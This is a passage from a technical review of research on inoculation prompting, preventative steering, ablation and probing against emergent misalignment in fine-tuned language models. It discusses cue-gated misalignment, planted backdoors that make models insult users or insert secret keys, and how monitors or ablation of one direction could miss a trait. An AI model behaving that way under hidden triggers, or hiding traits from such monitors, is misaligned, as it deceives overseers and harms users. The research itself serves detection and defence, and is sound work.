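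In those nine models, restoring the inoculation prompt brought the rate to almost 100%, higher than it had been without any protection. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the trait. With an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. When a different inoculation prompt was used in training, the trait appeared only with prompts very close to that one, so the wording matters a lot.

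Grant and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can also come to depend on a prompt that never mentions it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers in capital letters, using one fixed prompt that asked only for capitals. When tested without the prompt, the model reached 18% of the unprotected malice score, but under another published training recipe it reached 79%.

Inoculation leaves a weaker gate when the prompt already elicits the behavior in the training data. In the toy model, if the prompt alone raises the trait to level e before training, training has to supply only the remaining 1 − e, so the model learns less of both a and c. Dubiński and colleagues tested this idea with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. They compared answers the model wrote itself under the inoculation prompt (on-policy data) with answers written by another model (off-policy data).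 In a separate experiment, they added the written reasoning behind each answer.

| Model | Training answers | Misaligned under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model with reasoning, then stripped of it | 6.3% |
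| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same answers with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training on on-policy data roughly halved the rate of context-dependent misalignment in GPT-4.1 and removed misalignment under similar or opposite prompts. In a related test, on-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, context-dependent misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable for the model, as expected if the context dependence comes from what the prompt doesn't explain about those answers.

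In DeepSeek-V3.1, 12.1 of the 15.3 points of improvement appeared even when the answers came without their reasoning. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than the reasoning, such as the answers themselves or the empty reasoning markers left in the data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that written reasoning acts as a longer inoculation because it gives a harmless explanation for each wrong answer, but this could explain only the rest of the gain.

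### A gate built during midtraining

A made-up cue might confine a trait to one context more cleanly than an English instruction, because ordinary prompts would never resemble it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, using Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary. In a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, they trained it on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by that token, and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the system prompt.

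Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning but no special documents. On six broader tests, average misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% for that model. The researchers then told the model in plain English, without using the new token, that it was in some special mode.

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
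|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |

The word "quarantine" brought risky advice back to about the level of the model without the documents. Before the risky-advice training, all four prompts produced the same rates of 0% and 2%, so the prompts alone don't cause the misalignment. "Sandbox" and "simulation" share no wording with the token, which suggests that the gate responds partly to the idea of being in a special setting.

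O'Brien and colleagues also observed gating after reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test. They rewarded the model both for dangerous advice and for obeying detailed formatting instructions. Adding new formatting instructions to the test questions made the models with special midtraining noticeably more misaligned, even without the token, but barely changed the models trained with inoculation prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these models already associate misbehaviour with the explicit inoculation prompt, and so associate it less with the formatting, but they did not test this.

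### Predicting triggers from hidden states

The triggers in these experiments include opposites and near-irrelevant phrases, so a list of prompts that sound like the training prompt will miss some of them. Kwon and colleagues asked whether the model's activations are a better guide. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared it with the average activation at the same position over the inoculated training examples. For a system prompt t, their score is

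similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

where h(q, t) is the activation on question q with system prompt t, and μ is the training average. They computed the scores on one set of questions and measured misalignment on another.

Across system prompts, the rank correlation between this hidden-state similarity and the misalignment rate was 0.89 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.77 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Text similarity, measured by a separate embedding model that compared the wording and meaning of each prompt with the inoculation prompt, had correlations of only 0.67 and 0.51. The gap was much wider for a harmless trait, writing in capitals, where the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for hidden-state similarity and −0.24 and −0.19 for text similarity.

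Part of the advantage may come from the choice of layer. Kwon and colleagues compared layers and chose the one with the highest correlation, apparently on separate trigger prompts, while the text measure had no setting to tune. They also predicted each prompt's raw misalignment rate rather than the increase over the original model's rate on the same prompt. Their list included direct requests for bad advice, which resemble the inoculation prompt and might get bad answers from any model. These objections apply less to the capitals, where the text measure failed completely.

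The method could considerably reduce the computation needed to search for triggers. Computing the similarity takes one pass through the model per question, while Kwon and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question to measure misalignment. A developer could rank thousands of system prompts this way and sample answers only for the most suspicious. But computing the training average μ requires knowing which training examples were bad, and someone who received only the finished model wouldn't have that information. Kwon and colleagues also stress that their results are correlations, so the results don't show that the similarity itself triggers the behaviour.

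### What is known about steering and ablation

None of the studies by Dubiński, Kwon, O'Brien and their colleagues tested preventative steering, directional ablation or latent blocking. Dubiński and colleagues explicitly left steering out because it isn't a common part of production training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) does compare its method with preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning across nine setups. The method attaches a frozen adapter that produces the unwanted trait during training, then removes the adapter afterwards, much as preventative steering adds and removes a vector. The adapter method left much weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. This result is mildly encouraging for steering, but an adapter can represent far more of a trait than one vector can.

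The toy model gives a reason to test steered models with cues. Steering at strength ε during training on mixed data changes the fit to a + c·s(x) + ε, so training ends at a = −ε and c = 1. Once the developer removes the vector, the trait level is −ε on ordinary prompts and 1 − ε on prompts with the cue. At ε = 0.5, the model would look better than the original on a standard test but still show half the trait when the cue is present.

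The nearest experimental evidence comes from Grant and colleagues, who trained their models with one short system prompt and normally tested them with the same prompt. When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's malice score (ε = 2) fell from 33.3 to 4.8, and the inoculated model's score fell from 31.6 to 1.2. The unprotected model's score, which had been 91.7, fell by only 6.7 points.

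The remaining share therefore depends heavily on the test prompt. For steering, it is 36% under the training prompt but about 6% (4.8/85.0) under the other prompt. Both figures are correct for their own context, but the first matters more to a company that fine-tunes and deploys a model with the same system prompt. If that company tested only with the default prompt, it would greatly underestimate the remaining share.

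Grant and colleagues conclude that the protections are partly tied to the training context. Changing the system prompt may instead weaken malice by a similar amount in every model, with the drop barely visible in scores near the top of the scale. Suppose the trait's underlying strength is 10 in the unprotected model and 5 in the steered one, the prompt change lowers both by 2, and any strength above 7 gives a score near 90. The unprotected model would fall to 8 and still score near 90, while the steered model would fall to 3 and its score could drop most of the way to zero.

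Their other results also fit this account. Models trained with a random steering vector, which retained 98% of the malice, lost only 5.3 points under the new prompt. Models trained with sycophancy prompts, which had intermediate malice scores on average, lost 51.1 points. A fairer comparison would use an unprotected model with an intermediate score, such as the one Grant and colleagues trained on milder malicious answers, which scored 34.3. If its score also falls sharply under the new prompt, the protection did not make the malice depend on the prompt.

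### The same direction or a different one

A persona vector is adequate for a gated trait if the cue activates the ordinary malice direction. In that case, the trait goes undetected only because the tests omit the cue. Ablating or penalizing that direction during training would still target the right direction, because the bad training examples contain the cue. A monitor reading that direction would also detect the trait in deployment as soon as a user supplied the cue. If the cue activates a different direction, ablation, the training penalty and monitoring could all fail.

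The models' behaviour is weak evidence that context-dependent misalignment shares a direction with ordinary emergent misalignment. In the contexts that triggered misbehaviour, the models Dubiński and colleagues studied showed the same wide range of it as ordinary emergently misaligned models, including harmful advice, extreme views and deception. Dubiński and colleagues also cite work by Lasnier and colleagues on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model switch languages. The attention heads that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language, so the backdoor seems to reuse existing components.

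Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Soligo and colleagues, which found distinct linear representations for broad misalignment and misalignment confined to one task. They take this as support for separate unconditional and conditional parts. The connection is loose, because a model that gives bad advice only on medicine isn't the same as one that misbehaves on every subject once it sees a cue.

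Research on removing backdoors offers more direct evidence. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, planted backdoors in two chat models with 4 billion parameters. The trigger made the model insult the user, refuse the request or insert a secret key into code. They computed a backdoor direction b at each layer by subtracting the mean activation on ordinary prompts and answers from the mean on triggered ones. Only the triggered examples contain the cue, a contrast that ordinary extraction lacks.

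Removing b from the weights reduced the backdoor success rate, averaged over six backdoors, from 99.5% to 1.67% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. One direction per layer can therefore capture most of a gated behaviour, but the method requires knowing the trigger. Its targets are also mostly fixed phrases, which may be simpler than a trait.

The direction b overlapped with directions the models use to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, simply removing b raised harmful responses by 14 points. Kim and colleagues therefore edit each writing matrix W so that it stops writing along b but keeps writing as before in a four-dimensional refusal subspace. If q is the part of b outside that subspace, the edit is

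W′ = W − q(bᵀW)/‖q‖²

For example, if b = (0.6, 0.8) and the first axis represents refusal, then q = (0, 0.8), and a column (1, 1) of W becomes (1, −0.75). The new column's dot product with b is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and its refusal component is still 1. With this edit and a further correction for changes in earlier layers, harmful responses rose by 5.8 points.

The backdoor that made the model refuse is the most informative case, because refusal is a behaviour with known directions of its own. Triggered refusals extended into the refusal subspace as far as genuine refusals of harmful requests did, but differed from them along b. After the edit, triggered prompts no longer produced the refusal component, while harmful prompts still did. This suggests that the gated behaviour used the ordinary refusal directions and that a separate component, specific to the trigger, switched them on. (That component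 might also partly represent the trigger text or the fixed wording of the refusal.)

If malice works the same way, a persona vector would capture much of the gated behavior. But even an ungated trait may not stay on the known direction. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt ablated their misalignment direction in a fully fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment fell only from 21.4% to 9.8%.

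Researchers could measure the direction behind a gate by having the original and fine-tuned models read the same texts, with and without the cue:

d = [m_tuned(cue) − m_tuned(no cue)] − [m_original(cue) − m_original(no cue)]

Each m is a mean activation. Subtracting the second bracket removes the original model's response to the cue, and the subtraction within each bracket removes any change that fine-tuning made regardless of the cue. In the simple case at the start, the result is exactly u, and its cosine with v measures how much the two directions overlap.

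Ablating v on cued prompts, with a random direction ablated as a control, would then test whether the behaviour depends on v. The inoculated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models of Kwon and colleagues would suit this experiment well because their cue is known and the malice vector for the same base model already exists.

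## Probing a trained model for what the intervention missed

Developers who don't know which cue or direction carries the rest of a trait can search for it by training a new probe on the part of the activations that the intervention left alone. No known published study has done this in full on a model protected by preventative steering or latent blocking. Tang and colleagues, for example, measured only behaviour, so their results can't show how the steered models continued to hallucinate.

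### What makes a probe independent

Suppose a developer extracts a malice vector from answers to 20 questions, steers with it during fine-tuning, and then trains a probe on answers to the same 20 questions. Both the vector and the probe will miss any form of malice that those questions don't bring out. An independent probe needs different questions, system prompts and kinds of answer. If the extraction answers were paragraphs of chat, for example, the probe could be trained on code, lists and one-line replies.

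Probing should also cover several layers, because the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the one where it matters most. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, to track how deeply brackets were nested. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 11 (98.8%), but ablating the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

The probe's extraction method should also differ from the intervention's. If the intervention used SAE latents, a probe on the raw activations can also detect information in the SAE's error term, which the latents don't capture. The second latent search by Ustaomeroglu and Qu was a useful check, but it wasn't independent because it reused the SAE, layer and prompts of the first.

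Finally, the probe must not be used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. Suppose a developer trains ten models that have the same amount of the trait, and the probe's scores have random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest score will be about 4.6 points too low on average. A developer who picks that model needs a new probe and new data to measure how much of the trait is left.

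### The procedure

1. **Collect behaviour.** Put the same prompts to the base, unprotected and protected models, and have a judge score the answers for the trait. Label each prompt by whether it usually brings out the trait. The labels should come from the protected model if it still shows the trait often enough, and otherwise from the unprotected model.
2. **Record activations.** Run all three models on the same prompts and save the activation at the last prompt token, before any answer exists. A probe that reads finished answers may only recognise cruel text, which a harmless model can represent perfectly well.
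3. **Project out the targeted directions.** Use the directions from the original intervention, and apply the projection to the same vector that the intervention edited. Jiang warns that software can return a slightly different one. For one model family, the standard output for the last layer has already gone through an extra normalisation step.
4. **Train new probes.** For each model, train a linear probe and a small non-linear one on what remains.
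5. **Test on unseen contexts.** Hold out whole questions, formats and system prompts, so that rewordings of one question never appear in both training and test data.
6. **Compare.** Repeat the training with shuffled labels, and compare the protected model with the base model. As a check that the probe works at all, train it on the unprotected model's complete activations.

Step 4 matters because an old probe can fail even when the activations still contain the information. Jiang ablated probe directions in small models that tracked brackets or the parity of a string of bits, then trained new probes on the ablated activations. The new probes did as well as the old ones, with scores of 1.000 before and after ablation in one model, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another.

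In Jiang's example, a model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe may use only the first entry. Projecting out that entry leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still recover y from the second entry. Ablating the mean difference would have removed both copies, which is why linear probes fail by construction on the data used to compute such an ablation.

That failure may not carry over to new data. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) removed three contrastive directions from a medical language model's activations. Accuracy in classifying the model's errors fell from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to derive the directions. When the directions were derived from one half of the data and tested on the other, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

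Developers can also repeat the projection, as in *Null It Out*, until no linear probe beats chance. In Jiang's four-layer models, whose activations had 128 entries, this usually required removing more than 60 directions and often reached the limit of 100. The method usually removes more than necessary, so the count overstates how many dimensions the information occupies. Removing that many directions can damage a model whatever they represent, so Jiang compares each removal with the removal of a random subspace of the same size.

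### Three possible results

This invented example uses 400 test prompts, half of which bring out the trait in the unprotected model, so chance accuracy is 50%. "Remainder" means the activations after projecting out the targeted directions.

| Result | Unprotected model, complete activations | Base model, remainder | Protected model, remainder | Protected model, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
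| Nothing found | 90% | 51% | 52% | 50% |
| Already readable | 90% | 82% | 83% | 50% |
| Newly readable | 90% | 54% | 81% | 50% |

With 400 independent prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so 52% is not distinguishable from chance. If the 400 prompts are ten rewordings each of 40 questions, the standard error could be as high as 8 points.

A null result applies only to the layers, contexts and probe types tested. Adding a small non-linear probe widens the search but doesn't make it exhaustive. Jiang cites earlier work in which a concept was erased so that one non-linear classifier could no longer detect it, but another still could.

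If the trait was already readable in the base model, the probe gives no evidence that training added a new signal. The prompts that bring out the trait may share a topic, such as money, which the base model already represents. But the intervention may still have missed something in the protected model, because fine-tuning can make a model act on a signal it already had. OpenAI's toxic persona latent, for instance, came from an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o.

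A developer could look for such a change by applying the base model's probe, without retraining it, to both models' activations on the same prompts. A higher average output on the fine-tuned model would mean that fine-tuning had moved the activations toward the trait side of a distinction already present in the base model. Since any fine-tuning moves activations somewhat, the comparison also needs a model fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain.

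A newly readable trait is the most worrying result, and the 27-point gap in the example is far too large to be sampling error. But it could still have a harmless explanation. Training on financial advice might make the model represent finance more clearly, which would help the probe if most of the trait-eliciting prompts were about finance. In that case, the activations of the model fine-tuned on good financial advice should show the same gain.

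### What shuffled labels can and cannot catch

Shuffling the labels mostly detects mistakes in the test, such as the same prompt appearing in both training and test data. No probe should beat chance on new examples when the labels are random.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter control for probes of grammar. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed by memorising words. They defined selectivity as

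selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For traits, a developer could give each question a random label and test the probe on new wordings of the same questions. If the probe scores 90% on the trait and 75% on the random labels, its selectivity is only 15 points, and much of its accuracy may come from recognising the questions.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a reason to report the two kinds of probe separately. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so selectivity also depends on how much detail the model's activations contain.

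### Probes that recognise the adapter, the topic or the style

A probe can pass the shuffled-label test and still detect something other than its intended target. Zolfaghari (2026) gives an example in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari trained one adapter on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, then trained probes to distinguish the "honest" variant's activations from the "dishonest" variant's.

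The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 at the best layer. In the original models, the same procedure reached only 0.72 to 0.84. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was about 0.50, as it was for a probe that used only answer length. A probe that used only vocabulary variety reached at most 0.59.

Zolfaghari then trained two more adapters on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes could tell those two apart just as well, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward. Each adapter evidently changes the activations in a recognisable way, whatever its training data.

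The fingerprint could explain the entire gain from fine-tuning. In the original model, the two classes differ only in the text, but after fine-tuning they also come from two different models. Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from honesty because their directions had an average cosine below 0.05. This is weak evidence, since the honest and dishonest adapters would have their own arbitrary differences, which need not resemble those between another pair of adapters.

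The probes also worked on MMLU questions, with an AUROC above 0.99 in four of the five models. But the same two adapters produced those activations, so a probe that only distinguished the adapters would have worked there too. A better test would be to train several adapters on each kind of data and evaluate the probe on a pair that wasn't used to train it. The procedure above avoids the problem by comparing prompts within one model, where any constant effect of the adapter on activations is the same for both classes.

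On reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on surface phrasing. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the transfer to MMLU, whose questions differ from the training questions much more than reworded ones do. Some other difference between the two tests may explain the lower AUROC.

High accuracy doesn't show what a probe has learned. *Probing the Probes* (2025) deliberately built probes that relied on spurious correlations, and they were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. A developer could test a probe for a trait such as malice on prompts that reverse the usual link between topic and trait, such as financial questions that the model answers well and cookery questions that it answers badly.

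### Signals the model does not use

Even a probe that reads the right property may be using a signal that has no effect on the model's answers. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weakly decodable features from steerable ones. A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe can read a correlated signal on data like the probe's training data. It is steerable if editing that signal changes the model's actions as a real change in the feature would. If the height of a mug is steerable, raising the value the probe reads should make the robot reach higher.

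Jiang removed 23 directions at one layer of a small model, after which a new linear probe could no longer read the parity of the input (0.514, where chance is 0.5), yet the model still solved the task. In most of the other parity runs, removing the readable subspace destroyed most of the model's performance, while removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Models therefore often use the information a probe can read, but this has to be checked in each case.

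A single failed steering test doesn't prove that a signal is unused either. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering along a probe's direction at one layer changed the activations there, but the change faded within a few layers and didn't affect behaviour. Steering at a range of layers carried the change through to the output.

Zolfaghari's steering test was inconclusive for another reason. Steering strong enough to have a measurable effect often produced repetitive gibberish, which the automatic scoring couldn't grade sensibly. Causal tests are needed to determine whether a protected model uses a newly readable signal.

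### Too few examples of the trait

A probe can't learn to detect a trait that its training prompts never bring out. This is a particular problem after a partly successful intervention. If a protected model shows the trait on 1% of prompts, a set of 400 prompts yields about four positive examples, and a trait that appears only in certain contexts may yield none.

The choice of test set can determine whether there are enough examples to train a probe. In the two Qwen models that Tang and colleagues steered with a hallucination vector, compliance nearly disappeared on HarmBench, but on XSTest's unsafe prompts it levelled off at 25–30% in the smaller model and 37–43% in the larger one. HarmBench alone would have provided very few examples of harmful compliance for training a probe, even though the models still complied with many unsafe requests.

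Another option is to train the probe on the unprotected model, which gives plenty of bad answers, and apply it to the protected one. Some evidence suggests that probes transfer between related models. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained probes for harmful behaviour on several emergently misaligned models. The probes had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95 when the training and test data came from the same model, and they beat chance in all 30 pairings where the data came from different models. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on a base model also worked on its instruction-tuned version.

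None of these models was trained with an intervention that blocked a direction. A transferred probe is fitted to the pathway that ordinary training produces, and training with the intervention may produce a different one. A positive result would be informative, but a negative result would be only weak evidence against new pathways.

### Directions from the difference between two models

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base gives a second source of directions, one that needs no description of the trait and no labels. Both models read the same prompts, and the researcher averages the change:

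d = average over prompts of [average over tokens of (h_tuned − h_base)]

To search for what an intervention missed, one would remove the targeted part of the difference d and add the remainder, (I − P)d, to the base model. If the trait appears, fine-tuning has moved the activations in an untargeted direction that can produce it. Removing the targeted part is essential after preventative steering. Grant and colleagues' steered model ended up below its base along the malice vector, so adding all of d could suppress the malice that the remainder would produce.

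*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tested complete differences from unprotected models. It fine-tuned six models on insecure code, computed each difference d from 6,000 coding requests without their answers, and added 3d to the original models at a few layers. The table gives the share of answers to StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests that were coherent and harmful.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original plus 3d |
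|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Differences from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so training an adapter isn't enough on its own to cause it. Differences from models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice also made Qwen3.5-27B more harmful. The method can therefore find directions that change a model's behavior without anyone naming a trait.

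This method can also find directions that the fine-tuned model barely uses. Fine-tuning didn't make Gemma or Llama more harmful on this test, but steering with their differences did. Part of the reason is the steering strength of 3d, which is three times the actual average change. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, adding 1d produced only 0.3% harmful answers. The rate peaked at 37.4% with 2.5d, and with 5d only four of the 313 answers were coherent. StrongREJECT also measures compliance with harmful requests, so part of the effect may be a loss of refusals rather than emergent misalignment.

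The same experiments suggest that guarding a single direction would miss part of the change. When steering used only the part of the difference inside a small subspace, harmful answers rose quickly as the subspace grew to about four dimensions, then levelled off at ten. Steering at layers 22 to 25 of Qwen3.5-27B had the largest effect, while steering at layers 24 and 25 alone had almost none.

A difference vector may mostly represent the subject of the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the activation differences for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models over the first five tokens of unrelated web text. They gave the results to a language-model agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases with five queries to the models,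 compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 queries but no access to the differences.

Steering with the difference for a model trained on risky financial advice produced text about high-growth stocks. To isolate the trait, a researcher could subtract the activations of a model trained on good financial advice instead, much as Vetter and colleagues did with latents.

Projections onto these directions need their own baseline. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a preference for owls as it passed between successive generations of models. After ten generations, the models' projections onto an owl direction were between 11.8 and 14.3, overlapping with the 11.7 to 12.2 range for a decoy direction with no owl content. Sham directions, computed from two halves of the same neutral data, reached 9.1 to 13.0 at their 95th percentile. Steering distinguished the owl direction from the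 decoy much better, because the owl direction made the base model write about owls and the decoy hardly ever did.

Minder and colleagues also tried concept ablation fine-tuning and found that it did little to remove the traces. This is one of the few published cases where researchers looked inside models after training with ablation. The traces concerned the subject of the training data, so they don't show that an unwanted trait survived.

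Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed the traces much more effectively. Adding one part web text to ten parts training data weakened them substantially, and with equal parts the agent could no longer reliably identify the objective. Chat training on broad data left few traces or none. A difference computed on unrelated text could therefore miss a trait learned from mixed data. Mixed data can also confine a trait to prompts with a particular cue, so the prompts used to compute d should include any cues the developer suspects.

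## Tracing the remaining trait to its causes

To find out whether a model uses a signal that a probe has detected, researchers have to measure how the output responds to each part of the activation. These measurements also estimate how much of the trait passes through the targeted directions.

### Splitting the change in the output

The calculation starts with an output measure m that, unlike a judge's score, changes smoothly with the activations. A natural choice is the log-odds of a trait-showing continuation over a neutral one. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses a log-probability difference of this kind to compare a base model with one trained on human preferences.

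Let Δh be the change in the activation at one layer from the base model to the fine-tuned model on the same text. Let ∇m be the gradient of m with respect to that activation, computed through the fine-tuned model's later layers. To first order,

change in m ≈ ∇m·PΔh + ∇m·(I − P)Δh

with both terms summed over tokens. Suppose fine-tuning moved the activation 3 units along a single targeted direction, and m rises by 0.3 per unit. The targeted part then contributes 0.9. If the rest contributes 1.5, the total is 2.4, which multiplies the odds of the trait-showing continuation by about 11. The share outside the targeted directions is 1.5/2.4, or 62.5%.

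These two terms leave out weight changes in the later layers, which can raise m even when the activation keeps its base value. If those changes add another 0.6, residual pathways account for 2.1 of 3.0, or 70%.

The terms can also have opposite signs. Preventative steering can leave a model below its base along the trait vector, so the targeted part might contribute −0.6 and the rest 3.0, for a total of 2.4. The share outside the targeted directions would then be 125%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, to first order. One part can therefore exceed the whole only when the rest has the opposite sign. A developer should report both contributions, because a percentage alone doesn't show how much they cancel.

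### When the slope changes along the way

A gradient describes the response to a very small change, and fine-tuning may make a larger one. Suppose the distance from the base activation to the fine-tuned one is 1, and m rises with the targeted part at a slope of 3 for the first third of that distance, then stays flat. The gradient at the base activation gives the targeted part a contribution of 3, but its actual contribution is 1. If the rest of the change raises m at a constant slope of 1, it also contributes 1. Half of the increase in m then comes from outside the targeted directions, compared with the quarter estimated from the gradient.

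The gradient gives 3 + 1 at the base activation, which puts 25% outside, and 0 + 1 at the fine-tuned activation, which puts 100% outside. The coverage measured for the same model therefore depends on where one computes the gradient.

Averaging the gradient along the straight path between the two activations fixes this:

ḡ = ∫₀¹ ∇m(h_base + tΔh) dt

In the example, the targeted slope averages 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is correct. The terms ḡ·PΔh and ḡ·(I − P)Δh add up exactly to the change in m caused by the activation. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with gradients at several points, a method called integrated gradients.

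### When the two parts depend on each other

A developer can also patch each part separately, using four runs that all keep the fine-tuned later layers in place. The first run uses the base activation throughout, the second takes only the targeted part from the fine-tuned model, the third takes only the rest, and the fourth takes both. Suppose the trait score rises by 10 points with the targeted part alone, 20 with the rest alone, and 60 with both.

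The targeted part accounts for 10 of the 60 points (17%) if it is added first, but 40 points (67%) if it is added second, raising the score from 20 to 60. The share differs because 30 of the points appear only when both parts are present, and whichever part is added last gets credit for all 30.

Averaging the two orders gives the targeted part (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points, or 42%. This average is the Shapley value from game theory. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends it for bank forecasts, where replacing inputs one at a time creates the same problem. If the trait score is 10x + 20y + 30xy, where x and y run from 0 to 1 as each part moves from its base value to its fine-tuned value, the path-averaged gradient also gives 25 points. But the two methods can disagree, as with an interaction of the form x²y, where the path average gives x two thirds of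 the credit and the Shapley value gives it half.

Splitting the joint 30 points equally is a convention, so the four original scores are more informative than any single share. They also answer a more practical question. If a developer blocked the targeted part of this finished model, 20 of the 60 points would remain. (The remaining share after protected training could be higher, because training can build up other routes.)

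*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two extreme cases of how two parts of a model can produce a trait. In an AND arrangement, the trait needs both parts, so removing either one stops it. In an OR arrangement, each part is enough by itself, so removing only one changes nothing. In the OR case, a developer who restored the targeted part to its base value and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using that part.

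Whether two parts appear to interact also depends on the scale. Suppose each part adds 2 to the log-odds of a bad answer, starting from −6. Their effects are additive in log-odds, but the rate of bad answers rises from 0.2% to 1.8% with either part alone and to 11.9% with both, which looks like a strong interaction.

### Estimating many components at once

A developer can measure the split directly because it takes only four runs per prompt. Gradients are more useful for screening thousands of attention heads or SAE latents, because attribution patching estimates every component's effect from a single backward pass. It multiplies each component's change in activation by its gradient.

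These estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match with exact patching (R² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patch. For a change δ, the leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. Doubling the change therefore roughly quadruples the error. When several components change together, the error also includes cross terms between them, like the 30 joint points above.

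The tested models had 124 million to 9 billion parameters. One task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and another was to supply a fact. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | One gradient | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 3.2% |
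| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Path averaging removed most of the error for names but little for facts. A different correction, based on second derivatives at five points, left almost the same errors on the fact tasks. Averaging over more steps would therefore probably not have helped much, although in theory a fine enough average is exact.

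The accuracy of attribution patching also varies with the model. In one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching (r = 0.089). *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small without improving accuracy, although the non-linear rescaling in layer normalisation seems a likely source of error.

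A few exact patches can correct many attribution patching estimates, because the errors follow a pattern. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that errors on one prompt tend to share a sign, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts. Corrections learned from a few prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task.

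All of these tests patch between two inputs to the same model. They don't show how accurate the estimates are for differences between a base model and its fine-tune, which involve changes at many tokens at once.

OpenAI has applied attribution to fine-tuned traits. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model trained to give inaccurate health information. For each latent direction d and token, they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the projection onto d returned to its average:

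attribution = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

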